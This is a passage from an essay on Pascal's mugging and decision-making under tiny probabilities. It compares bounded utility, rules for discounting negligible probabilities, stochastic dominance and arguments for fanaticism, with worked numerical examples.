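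But if the Wager works with finite stakes, so does the mugging. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) illustrates this with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a bet on a coin. If it lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. He admits that even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of even one head is one in a googolplex. Pascal calculates that humanity's expected gain is a thousand happy planets, so he accepts, and the coin lands tails. Satan makes similar offers on other planets, whose inhabitants reason as Pascal did, and the universe almost certainly ends up without any joy.

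A claimant who can threaten only finite punishments can still make the target's expected loss infinite, provided every year of torture is equally bad. He can do this by turning the St Petersburg game into a threat, with years of torture in place of rubles.

Kosonen uses gambles like this one to prove that continuity requires a limit on utility. If outcomes can keep doubling in value, some gamble over them has infinite expected utility, and even the smallest chance of playing it is better than any ordinary good. Hájek and Jackson say that continuity is compatible with unlimited utilities. They disagree with Kosonen because they differ on what counts as a gamble. Kosonen allows gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, and unlimited finite utilities can satisfy continuity only if nobody has to evaluate such gambles.

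### A limit of a million wallets

A utility scale is bounded if there is some number *M* such that no outcome, good or bad, has a utility greater than *M* in absolute value. Suppose the unit of utility is how bad it would be for the target to lose her wallet, and no punishment can count as more than a million times as bad as that. Her expected loss from refusing, in those units, is then at most a million times her credence in the threat.

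| Credence in the threat | Greatest expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 wallets |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 wallet |
| 1 in 10 million | a tenth of a wallet |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | a ten-billionth of a wallet |

If her credence is below one in a million, she should keep her wallet whatever the claimant threatens, even if he goes from a trillion years of torture to 3^^^^3 years or to eternity. This defence doesn't require her credence to fall as the stake grows, or opposite threats to cancel out.

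A limit on how bad a punishment can count as being won't protect everyone. If the limit is a million wallets, a person with a 1% credence in hell could still have an expected loss of 10,000 wallets, so the limit gives her no reason to ignore a preacher who threatens her with hell. The limit also has to be low enough, because at 10²⁰ wallets, even someone we think has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth could demand up to 10,000 wallets. As Kosonen notes, someone with a bounded scale will still pay a mugger something. If the wallet holds $100 and the limit is a million wallets, the threat in the last row of the table is worth a hundred-millionth of a dollar, which matters only if the mugger comes back a great many times.

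A target who sets the limit at a million wallets must prefer a chance of just under one in a million of the worst possible punishment to losing her wallet. This isn't obviously crazy, since people accept small risks of a horrible death whenever they drive to the shops. But it may seem less attractive when the punishment is endless torture.

Bounded scales have to treat very long punishments as almost equally bad. Suppose that *t* years of torture count for

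1,000,000 × *t* ÷ (*t* + 1,000)

wallets. A thousand years of torture then count for half a million. A trillion years count for about 999,999.999, and ten trillion for about 999,999.9999. The additional nine trillion years add less than a thousandth of a wallet, or about nine cents. Now offer the target a choice between two bets on a fair coin. In one, heads brings a trillion years of torture and tails brings nothing. In the other, heads brings ten trillion years and tails brings ten cents. By her own scale, she should choose the second bet and risk nine trillion more years of torture for a dime.

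Kosonen gives a similar example with lollipops. If enough people might already have unhappy lives, a bounded scale can favour a bet that adds a great many more unhappy lives if a coin lands heads and one more lollipop if it lands tails. Kosonen calls this ethically untenable. Philosophers who defend fanaticism cite implications like these as part of their case.

The target could try to soften the result by distinguishing how bad the torture is from how much it should count when she chooses between risks. She might say that ten trillion years are ten times as bad as one trillion, but that she is cautious in weighing large harms against small probabilities. Kosonen explains that this is possible only if amounts of welfare have a meaning independent of how we weigh risks. The philosopher and economist John Broome has suggested that they may not, and that calling one harm twice as bad as another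 may mean only that it counts twice as much when we weigh risks. If he is right, a target with a bounded scale has to say that the additional nine trillion years are hardly bad at all.

It is also hard to say where the limit should be. Continuity implies that there is one but not what it is, and nothing in anyone's experience of pain suggests setting it at the loss of a million wallets rather than a billion. The choice determines which threats the target may ignore. If she picks a figure because it lets her keep her wallet, she is open to the same charge Pascal faced when he changed his rule for the mugger's promises.

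Giving less weight to the future can limit how bad a punishment counts as being, without anyone choosing the limit directly. Hájek mentions the economist's point that an endless good has a finite total if each period counts sufficiently less than the one before. If every year counts 1% less than the previous year, an eternity of torture counts as much as 100 years at full weight. But if the torture begins a thousand years from now, it counts as only about a day and a half, which the target of the threat would hardly accept if she expected to experience it.

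### One person's good and the good of all

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to torture strangers, so a limit on how bad things can be for the target herself doesn't help against him. If she counts each stranger's torture as at most as bad as losing a million wallets, and adds these harms together, the mugger only has to threaten more strangers. She would need a limit on how bad the suffering of any number of people can be in total.

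Such a limit is harder to defend. A person may reasonably care less about her trillionth year than her first, but it is much less reasonable to say that a child's torture matters less because a great many other children have already been tortured, since this child suffers just as much. Kosonen points out that when the value of saving a certain number of lives is already close to the upper limit, a bounded scale makes it better to save them for sure than to take an almost certain chance of saving any larger number. The value of saving lives today could also depend on how happy people were in the distant past, because past happiness may already have used up most of the scale.

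Kosonen shows that there is also a conflict with adding up people's welfare. Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare in total. To combine this with a limit, we have to convert the total into a bounded number before weighing risks. Suppose that a total of *W* counts as *W* ÷ (*W* + 100), which is always less than 1. Alice has to choose between a safe option and a bet on a coin, and her choice affects nobody else. The other people will have very good lives if the coin lands heads and neutral lives if it lands tails, whatever she does. (The figures are only for illustration.)

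| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else's total welfare | 9,900 | 0 |
| Alice's welfare if she plays safe | 100 | 100 |
| Alice's welfare if she bets | 400 | 50 |

Alice values her own welfare on the same bounded scale. Playing safe is worth 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 to her. The bet is worth the average of 400 ÷ 500 and 50 ÷ 150, which is about 0.57, so it is better for her. For everyone else, the two options are equally good. But when we apply the scale to total welfare, playing safe is better, at about 0.75 compared with about 0.66 for the bet. If the coin lands heads, the total is already so close to the limit that Alice's extra 300 hardly count, while her loss on tails counts heavily.

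The bounded total therefore favours an option that is worse for Alice and better for nobody. This violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another for everyone, given the risks, and better for someone, then it is better overall. Utilitarians often use this principle to defend their theory, so they can't easily give it up. Kosonen does not treat this violation as a reason to ignore small probabilities instead, because doing so also violates the principle.

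A limit is therefore easier to defend when the mugger threatens to torture the target herself than when he threatens strangers. The leverage penalty has the opposite weakness, because it lowers her credence in a threat to a vast number of people but does nothing when she is the only victim. Using a limit for threats to herself and the penalty for threats to strangers would give her some answer to both, but she would still have to explain why her limit was a million wallets, and she might still refuse to believe the mugger after he had torn open the sky.

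## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

If the target can't defend a limit on how much a punishment's badness can count, she could accept that the torture would be as terrible as the claimant says and still refuse to act on such a tiny chance of it. People often ignore small risks in this way. A woman driving to the shops doesn't weigh the risk that a meteorite will hit her car, though she would admit that one could. The target can ignore the threat without lowering her credence in it, which might be one in 10 quadrillion. If the claimant then tears open the sky, her credence can rise in the usual way until she has to take him seriously.

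A common argument for maximizing expected utility is that it gives good results in the long run, because the average result over enough independent bets will almost certainly be close to the expected one. But a target who heard a new threat every second, each with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being true, would wait more than 300 million years on average for a real one. Kosonen points out that when the rare success will almost certainly never come, the long-run argument supports a policy other than maximizing expected utility.

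Very unlikely outcomes can determine what a person should choose even without a mugger. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) study someone who maximizes expected utility while her wealth grows over a long period. They find that her best choices generally depend on arbitrarily unlikely events, and that the hope of extraordinary wealth can lead her to make choices that will almost surely disappoint. Suppose, for example, that a gambler cares only about her expected wealth and can repeatedly stake everything on a fair coin that either multiplies her money by 2.5 or wipes it out. Each bet raises her expected wealth by a quarter, so she never stops. After 50 bets, her expected wealth is about 70,000 times what she started with, but the chance that she has any money is about one in a quadrillion.

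### Smith's permission and Monton's requirement

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, proposed in the eighteenth century that we should neglect very small probabilities. The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea in 2014 with his principle of rationally negligible probabilities, quoted in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The principle says that for any lottery a person faces, there is some probability above zero such that she can ignore any less probable outcome and still make a fully rational decision. Smith argues that every practical rule has some tolerance for error. If a plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, a carpenter can be a couple of millimetres out. Rethink Priorities replies that the carpenter has a reason for his tolerance, perhaps that the screws hold equally well, and that Smith needs a similar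 reason why ignoring small probabilities makes a decision no worse.

Bradley Monton, another philosopher, goes further and argues that a rational person *must* ignore very small probabilities because we live only once. Someone who maximizes expected utility may make her one life very likely to go badly for the sake of a prize she will almost certainly never win. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with two bets. The first gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000,000 and otherwise loses 10, while the second gives 990 for certain. The first bet's expected value is 0.01 higher, but a person who can play only once has a good reason to prefer the second.

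To apply either rule to Bostrom's mugger, Pascal drops the outcome in which he receives 1,000 quadrillion happy days and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This leaves only the loss of his wallet. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and Pascal's credence in the promise was 1 in 10 quadrillion, so Pascal must refuse. Smith's principle permits him to refuse only if he also assumes that his own threshold is above 1 in 10 quadrillion. The principle implies that each lottery has some threshold, but it might be lower than that. Kosonen also notes that Smith leaves room for exempting lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and the mugger's offer has only two that matter.

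It is hard to say why the threshold should be any particular number. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because he took that to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable men of that age don't worry about. Condorcet, a mathematician, preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. Monton bases his threshold on the roughly $50 he would pay to play the St Petersburg game, and thinks other people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

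Kosonen objects that no threshold rules out all the objectionable choices without also ruling out acceptable ones. Pascal gave the mugger a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance of having his powers, which is above Monton's threshold. If Pascal had been certain that a man with those powers would keep his word, Monton's rule would have required him to hand over his wallet for a large enough promised reward. It would be strange if Pascal could keep his wallet only because he also doubted the mugger's honesty. A blurred threshold might make the change less abrupt, but some probabilities clearly above it would still be far too small for most people to act on.

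### Unlikely parts of likely events

Almost any event is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a lottery that picks a whole number at random from −1 to some large number and pays the player that many dollars. Suppose the largest number is 19,998. Each of the 20,000 outcomes then has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and a player who uses Buffon's threshold ignores them all. She then has no outcomes left to evaluate the game with, although it pays about $10,000 on average and she can lose at most a dollar.

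Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as the same if the person doesn't prefer one to the other. This stops a reckless driver from dividing a crash into a thousand crashes at different points on the road and ignoring each one. But it doesn't help with Pruss's lottery, because the player prefers every number to the one below it.

Ignoring outcomes can also make a worse option look better. The simplest rule treats a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize as no better than no ticket. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties fixes this case, but Kosonen shows that it isn't enough in general. Her example uses a threshold of 3%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic short.

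| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Ticket B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Ticket B never pays less than ticket A and sometimes pays more. But the chance of $100 is below 3% for both tickets, so the rule removes that outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Ticket A then has a 50 in 99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, and ticket B has a 49 in 98 chance, worth $5. The rule therefore ranks ticket A higher even though it is the worse ticket, and a tie-breaker would not apply because the two values differ.

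Both problems come from deleting outcomes one at a time. Pruss suggests ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and adjusting only the two ends. He treats the very best outcomes, with a total probability of at most half the threshold, as no better than the best remaining outcome. Likewise, he treats the very worst as no worse than the worst remaining outcome. In his lottery with Buffon's threshold, this changes only two outcomes, so that $19,998 counts as $19,997 and the loss of a dollar counts as $0. The game is still worth about $10,000.

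Kosonen examines several rules of this kind. One of them treats the $100 prizes in her example as $10, so each ticket has a 51% chance of $10 and is worth $5.10. The rule then breaks the tie in favour of ticket B, which has the higher full expected value. If a target's credence in endless torture is one in 10 quadrillion, the rule treats the torture as no worse than the worst of the more likely misfortunes she faces, so the claimant gains nothing by making it longer.

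### Small risks that add up

Even a well-designed rule can lead people to ignore many small chances that together are large. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised this kind of objection in 2016. Rethink Priorities gives an example from Richard Yetter Chappell, in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people can each fire a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent one in a billion chance of stopping the asteroid. If they all fire, they have about a 63% chance of saving the world, but if each person ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires.

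A man who shoots into the air at a crowded celebration may give everyone a moment's excitement while exposing each of them to a negligible risk. Kosonen points out that each person's own prospects look better if he shoots, even though the bullet may be very likely to hit somebody.

Smith and Monton answer Isaacs that we should judge relevantly similar choices together. Pruss takes the same approach to someone who may live forever and keeps turning down small chances of a gigantic benefit. He would trim the results of a whole policy rather than those of each decision, so that small chances count if they come up often enough. In the asteroid case, this means considering what all the missiles could do. Kosonen finds it odd that a person's reason to fire should depend on how many launchers other people have, when her own missile has the same chance of hitting either way.

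Judging choices together could also help the mugger. If Pascal expects to meet ten muggers in his life, and each has an independent one in 10 quadrillion chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one is genuine is about one in a quadrillion. That is above Monton's threshold, so a large enough promise could make refusing them all the wrong policy. Pascal's best answer is that the muggers aren't independent. Most of his doubt is about whether there are any Operators of the Seventh Dimension, and if there are none, no mugger is genuine, however many he meets.

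### Paying for a sure loss

Under these rules, a series of choices can lead to a sure loss. Kosonen considers this one of the hardest problems for them, and trimming doesn't remove it. Suppose a woman ignores outcomes with a total probability below 2%. Somebody offers her a free ticket with a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of a coin toss. She wins $1 on heads and loses $1 million on tails. If the toss comes up, she can call it off and receive nothing.

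1. She would certainly call it off, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far from negligible.
2. The free ticket therefore gives her a 98% chance of $1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 98 cents to her.
3. Without the right to call off the toss, the ticket would give her a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. She ignores the loss, so that ticket is worth 99 cents.
4. She therefore pays half a cent to give up the right.

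She could have had the same gamble without paying, by taking the free ticket and letting the coin fall. The calculation would be the same if the outcome were losing $1 billion or being tormented forever.

She might avoid the payment by taking the free ticket and resolving in advance not to call off the toss. Kosonen thinks this is no better, because she would then have to accept a 50% chance of losing $1 million when she could walk away. Kosonen acknowledges that someone who already accepts the 1% risk may not see why committing herself to it is irrational.

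At Monton's threshold, the most a person would pay to give up such a right on a $1 ticket is far less than a trillionth of a cent, so nobody could make significant money this way. The example matters because she values the same gamble differently depending on when she considers it. But people who maximize expected utility with no upper limit on utility are also open to sure losses, through series of choices with infinitely many possible outcomes, so consistency doesn't count only in their favor.

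### The magician and the warlord

The mugger's story may deserve to be ignored for some reason other than its low probability. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two requests for his pocket change. In one, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the first and accept the second, and he thinks many people would do the same.

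A threshold can't easily explain this difference, since both successes are extremely improbable. Kaczmarek explains it by saying that the spell, unlike snow in Los Angeles, doesn't fit what he believes about the world. Ten heads in a row are also improbable, but they wouldn't require anyone to revise physics. He first proposes that we may ignore possibilities that would require a big enough change to our picture of the world.

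But serious physicists disagree about what the world is like. Suppose someone is evenly torn between two theories of gravity, and has built a device that will destroy the Earth if the first is true and do nothing if the second is. He plainly shouldn't switch it on, even though the disaster is wildly far-fetched by the standards of the second theory.

Kaczmarek therefore reintroduces probability, calling an outcome outlandish if it happens only on models of the world that together receive a tiny part of a person's credence. She may ignore outlandish outcomes, but she doesn't have to. The magician's success is outlandish for nearly everyone. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely, but it can happen on models that nearly everyone accepts, so the warlord's offer still counts.

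This test still needs a threshold, because someone must judge how much credence is "tiny". But it applies the threshold more sensibly, since a person can't make an ordinary risk small enough to ignore by describing it in more detail. It gives less protection against a mugger whose story involves no magic. Kaczmarek argues that anyone who keeps raising the reward must eventually claim something fantastic, since there are limits to what one person can do in the world as we understand it. But Balfour's mugger reaches ten quadrillion future lives with a story about a plague, a vaccine and an unpaid electricity bill.

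Kaczmarek notes a similar proposal by Martin Smith, who is not the Smith of the earlier principle. He measures the risk of an outcome by how abnormal it would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. If a short drive to the shops ends in somebody's death, there must be an explanation, such as failed brakes or a child in the road. If a marked ticket comes up in a fair draw, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to come up. We may therefore ignore the risk of the drive, but not the risk of a lottery that kills an innocent person if one ticket in a billion comes up. An Operator of the Seventh Dimension would need a great deal of explanation, so Pascal may ignore him too.

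On this account, "either this or that" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so nobody can divide a normal event entirely into abnormal parts. But for the same reason, combining abnormal risks never produces a normal one, however probable the combination is. Suppose that a roof will fall if any one of 20 supports fails, and that each independently has a 3% chance of failing, though a failure would need a special explanation. The roof has a 46% chance of falling, but its fall is no more normal than the failure of a single support. Someone who ignored the risk of one support failing would therefore have to ignore the risk of the roof falling too. Kaczmarek also suspects that Martin Smith would let us ignore the snow in Los Angeles, which is the case he most wants to keep.

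A simpler view is that Pascal *knows* the mugger is lying and should reason from what he knows. Kosonen shows that this can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose a woman knows that she won't guess all seven numbers in a lottery, but will stop knowing it if she guesses five. She holds a ticket that pays a modest prize for five, and she can foresee that if she guesses five, she will exchange it for a ticket that pays a great prize for seven. She now considers the second ticket worthless, so she pays to prevent the exchange.

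### When the evidence is too coarse

Rethink Priorities distinguishes known chances from credences about what the world is like, and argues that ignoring small probabilities is easier to defend when they are credences. A gambler at an honest roulette table can say that the ball has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12, but the figure of 1 in 10 quadrillion for the mugger has no such basis. A person's evidence may be too coarse to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion from 1 in 10 trillion, or from zero, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide.

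Monton makes a related point with a second mugger. Suppose one man promises Pascal a billion dollars for his wallet, but Pascal might later meet another who would promise two billion for it. If the second payment is more than half as likely as the first, Pascal should keep the wallet for now. He can't tell whether it is, and there are endless similar possibilities. Monton concludes that Pascal does best to ignore them all.

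On this account, the threshold is justified because it depends on how precise the evidence is. A physicist with precise measurements may have to count a probability that a person in an alley can ignore. The principles of rational choice stay the same below the threshold, but the person can no longer apply them.

However, coarse evidence is a reason to treat one in 10 quadrillion and zero alike, but it doesn't show that both should count as zero. Suppose the chance of a missile stopping the asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rethink Priorities admits that rounding it down to zero seems reckless. It suggests that someone whose evidence allows a range of credences may choose among them on practical grounds, and should choose a high one here because wasting a missile is much better than losing the Earth.

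The mugger can use the same argument to say that, because losing a wallet is much better than endless torture, Pascal should choose a high credence in the threat. Rethink Priorities' best answer is that rounding down is more acceptable when each option carries similar dangers. For example, a terrorist might steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards the Earth. That may be right, but then Pascal again relies on opposite threats that he can't compare.

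### Refusing without a cutoff

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) explores a theory that requires us to reject an option only if another option stochastically dominates it, which is a much weaker requirement than maximizing expected utility. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level.

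Taken alone, this permits almost any choice. The target has some chance of keeping all her money if she refuses the claimant, and no chance if she pays. Paying therefore doesn't dominate refusing, even if the threat has a 99% chance of being true.

But the value of her choice is only part of the total she cares about. The rest, which Tarsney calls the background, doesn't depend on her choice, and she is uncertain about it. He proves that if this uncertainty is large enough, an option with a higher expected value dominates. Dominance is harder to achieve when the option's advantage depends on a tiny probability of an extreme result.

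For example, suppose paying costs the target one happy day, and she gives the threat a credence of one in 10 quadrillion. Take any total, say 1,000 happy days. If the background is worth between 1,000 and 1,001 days, paying leaves her short of a total she would otherwise have reached. Paying can help her reach it only if the threat is true. So if the background has more than a one in 10 quadrillion chance of falling in that range, refusing gives her a better chance of reaching 1,000 days, and she may refuse.

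She needs only one such gap. If she is sure that the rest of her life, leaving the threat aside, will be worth between −30,000 and 30,000 happy days, at least one of the 60,000 gaps must have a chance of 1 in 60,000 or more. This reasoning doesn't depend on the length of the torture, so the claimant can't change the result by adding years. She also doesn't have to choose a threshold, because the comparison comes from her own uncertainty about her life.

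Oddly, the protection weakens as she becomes more uncertain. Someone who cares about all the value in the universe may spread her credence so thinly that no gap has even a one in 10 quadrillion chance, and dominance might then require her to pay. But if she is certain that there is a ceiling on how well things can go, refusing always gives her a better chance of getting close to it, so dominance never requires her to pay, however likely the threat is. Tarsney relies on people giving at least some weight to the total value in the world, about which everyone should be very uncertain.

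Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its denial. In his view, we must very often rank real-life options by expected value, and so must sometimes give great weight to probabilities that seem small, but we keep some freedom to do otherwise in sufficiently extreme cases. Pascal's mugging is presumably one of these cases.

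### A 5 per cent credence in hell

A man who grew up among believers may think there is a 5% chance that hell exists and that he will go there unless he returns to his church. That probability is 500 times Buffon's threshold and about 100 trillion times Monton's, so he could not ignore it under either. If returning would lower his chance of going there from 5% to 4%, that difference is also far too large to ignore.

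His fear of hell can even make him easier to mug. Under Pruss's trimming, a punishment is ignored only if it falls in the worst and least likely end of a person's prospects. For this man, hell already fills that end. He gives hell a 5% chance, and a mugger's threat of a trillion years of torture is milder than hell, so trimming leaves the threat at full value. He has to count the extra one in 10 quadrillion chance of torture, and a large enough threat will make him pay. Kosonen makes the same point about people who give heaven a real chance and therefore can't ignore a mugger's promise of bliss.

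She also describes how the man could avoid this problem. He can compare each option with what would happen if he did nothing, and ignore only the unlikely gains and losses that his choice would cause. Paying the mugger then brings a negligible chance of a benefit, while returning to church brings a one-percentage-point chance of one, so he may ignore the mugger but not the preacher. However, this version sometimes requires choosing a stochastically dominated option.

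Kaczmarek's test separates the two cases more directly. The man gives 5% credence to a model of the world that includes hell, which is too much to count as scarcely believing it, while the Seventh Dimension remains outlandish. The implications of Martin Smith's account are less clear. The man may be able to ignore damnation despite the 5% if it would be an extraordinary departure from everything his evidence leads him to expect, but not if his evidence suggests that sinners normally go to hell.

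Coarse evidence doesn't justify rounding the chance of hell down to zero either. He may only be able to say that the chance is between 1% and 10%, but that range excludes zero. He may still be unable to judge whether returning to *this* church would make hell less likely, since other churches warn that it would make hell more likely.

Tarsney's principle lets a person refuse the mugger, because most of his credence is still in ordinary lives, where the chance of some one-day gap is far above one in 10 quadrillion. If he cares only about himself and is certain that his possible happiness has an upper limit, the principle may also let him refuse the preacher, even if he thinks hell is more likely than not.

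## The case for letting tiny probabilities decide

Every rule for ignoring small probabilities has some awkward consequence, and a few philosophers conclude that we should not ignore them at all. They defend fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines this as the view that, for any finite value *v* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance *p* of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

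Russell (2021) states a matching principle for harms, called negative fanaticism, in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. According to this principle, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some other finite loss is so terrible that it is better to suffer the first for certain than to run that risk of the second. If it is true, a person who is threatened can't dismiss the threat merely because its probability is one in 10 quadrillion.

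Maximizing expected utility implies both principles if there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, but the principles are much weaker than that theory. Wilkinson looks for arguments that would persuade someone who rejects the theory.

He also asks how far to trust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Such poor judgment of small probabilities is a reason to distrust the feeling, but it isn't a reason to accept fanaticism.

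### Fifty thousand trades

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe a dying woman to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives her ten years with a probability of 0.999. She accepts, and he then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

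| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1 in 2 |
| 6,904 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁴ | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 36,823 | 10³⁶⁸²³ | about 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 46,029 | 10⁴⁶⁰²⁹ | about 1 in 10²⁰ |

She stops after 50,000 trades and dies shortly afterwards, as anyone could have predicted. Each trade looked excellent, but together they exchanged a year of life for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory about such choices must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

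- Recklessness, their name for fanaticism, says that the last ticket can be better than the first.
- Timidity says that at some point a slightly lower probability is too high a price for any finite increase in the prize.
- Non-transitivity says that *A* can be better than *B*, and *B* better than *C*, without *A* being better than *C*.

Someone who took the third way out could approve of every trade and still prefer her first ticket to her last. The devil could then lead her through all the trades and charge her to get her first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option, but they think it is fair to count their paradox as some evidence for it.

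The argument works with figures other than 0.1% and ten, as long as some fixed percentage cut in probability is always worth accepting for a large enough prize. In *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, an online discussion of Wilkinson's paper, a reader points out that the percentage must be fixed. If the cuts could shrink, the probability might go from 1 to 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16, and never fall below a half. Someone whose utilities have a limit could favor every one of those trades without being a fanatic. Wilkinson grants that somebody might find it easier to reject the assumption of a fixed percentage than to accept fanaticism.

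### The same trades with torture

For punishments, the chain starts with one year of torture for certain. That is better than a 99.9% chance of ten years, which is better than a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. After 46,029 steps, a year of torture for certain is better than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁶⁰²⁹ years. Losing a wallet is better than a year of torture, so the target should give up her wallet to avoid that chance.

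Rejecting a step in this chain is at least as hard as in the original. Someone might refuse the devil's later offers because she would eventually find a long life boring, but torture doesn't become harmless with repetition. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about suffering.

A target who won't pay has to say which step she rejects, and her answer depends on whether she caps how bad a punishment can be or ignores small probabilities. Suppose a thousand years of torture are as bad as losing half a million wallets, and no punishment is worse than losing a million. She then rejects the seventh step, because she would rather face a 99.3% chance of *endless* torture than a 99.4% chance of a million years. If she instead uses Monton's threshold for ignoring small probabilities, she accepts about 35,000 steps and then abruptly rejects the next.

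She might defend her refusal by saying that when a punishment is terrible enough, even a slight reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Beckstead and Thomas answer the same defence, applied to benefits, with an example about saving lives. A machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and will then save 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but the new design has a 1% failure rate, and if it fails it will save only 999. The engineer then offers a design that usually saves 100,000 and saves 998 if it fails. Each new design saves ten times as many people as the one before in nearly every case where the machine runs, and at worst one fewer. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if it fails. Anyone who thinks the original machine was at least as good as the final one must reject at least one of these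 improvements.

### Dyson's Wager and ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's main example is a donor with $2,000. She can buy bed nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers might run blissful minds for ever. Wilkinson calls this Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed the idea. The chance that the donation makes the difference might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but if it does, infinitely many happy lives will follow. If fanaticism is true, she should fund the research, and this would still hold if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

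Wilkinson admits that fanaticism goes against his own intuition, but he accepts it because he thinks people who reject it must let unrelated things affect their choices. The argument comes from population ethics, where critics of maximizing *average* happiness objected that this view makes the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

A limit on total value has a similar effect. Suppose that a total welfare of *W* counts as *W* ÷ (*W* + 100), as in Alice's case. A safe project is certain to add 10 units of welfare, and a risky one has a 5% chance of adding 1,000.

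| Welfare in ancient Egypt | Value the safe project adds | Expected value the risky project adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| 900 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |

The safe project is better if the ancient Egyptians had no welfare worth counting, and the risky one is better if they flourished. A donor would therefore need to find out how well they lived before choosing, although neither project affects them.

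The donor might reply that the past never matters to her, and that she prefers the safe project however things went. Wilkinson has a second argument, about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to learn. Tarsney proved that a risky option can stochastically dominate a safe one when there is enough uncertainty about value that the choice doesn't affect. So if the donor is uncertain enough about how the people of the Indus Valley fared, she should choose the risky project. Yet she knows that even after years of studying them, she would not think the risky project better, whatever she learned. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

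These arguments are strongest when the threat is to strangers, and Beckstead and Thomas leave open whether their version applies to a person's own good. In the online discussion, someone who appears to be Wilkinson replies that it is "at least a little plausible" that people may put a limit on their own utilities, but not at all plausible that they may do so in morality. Someone threatened with her own torture can therefore accept much of Wilkinson's case and still refuse to comply.

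### Russell's two results

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a timid person's choices depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Their argument rests on a general principle called separability, which says that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we add the same distant events to both. Russell found that separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true, at least when all that matters is the number of happy lives.

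His proof uses a version of the St Petersburg game. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, lottery *W* creates 2ⁿ happy lives. Lotteries *X* and *Y* also depend on one extra coin.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | 1 | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 |
| *Y* | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |
| *X* and *Y* together | 2 × 2ⁿ | 2 × 2ⁿ |
| *W* here and *W* far away | 2 × 2ⁿ | 2 × 2ⁿ |

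On their own, *X* and *Y* each give a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7, and so on. *W* gives a half chance of 2 lives, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on, so it is better than either. By separability, having *W* both here and far away must then be better than having *X* here and *Y* far away. But the two arrangements produce the same number of lives however the coins land.

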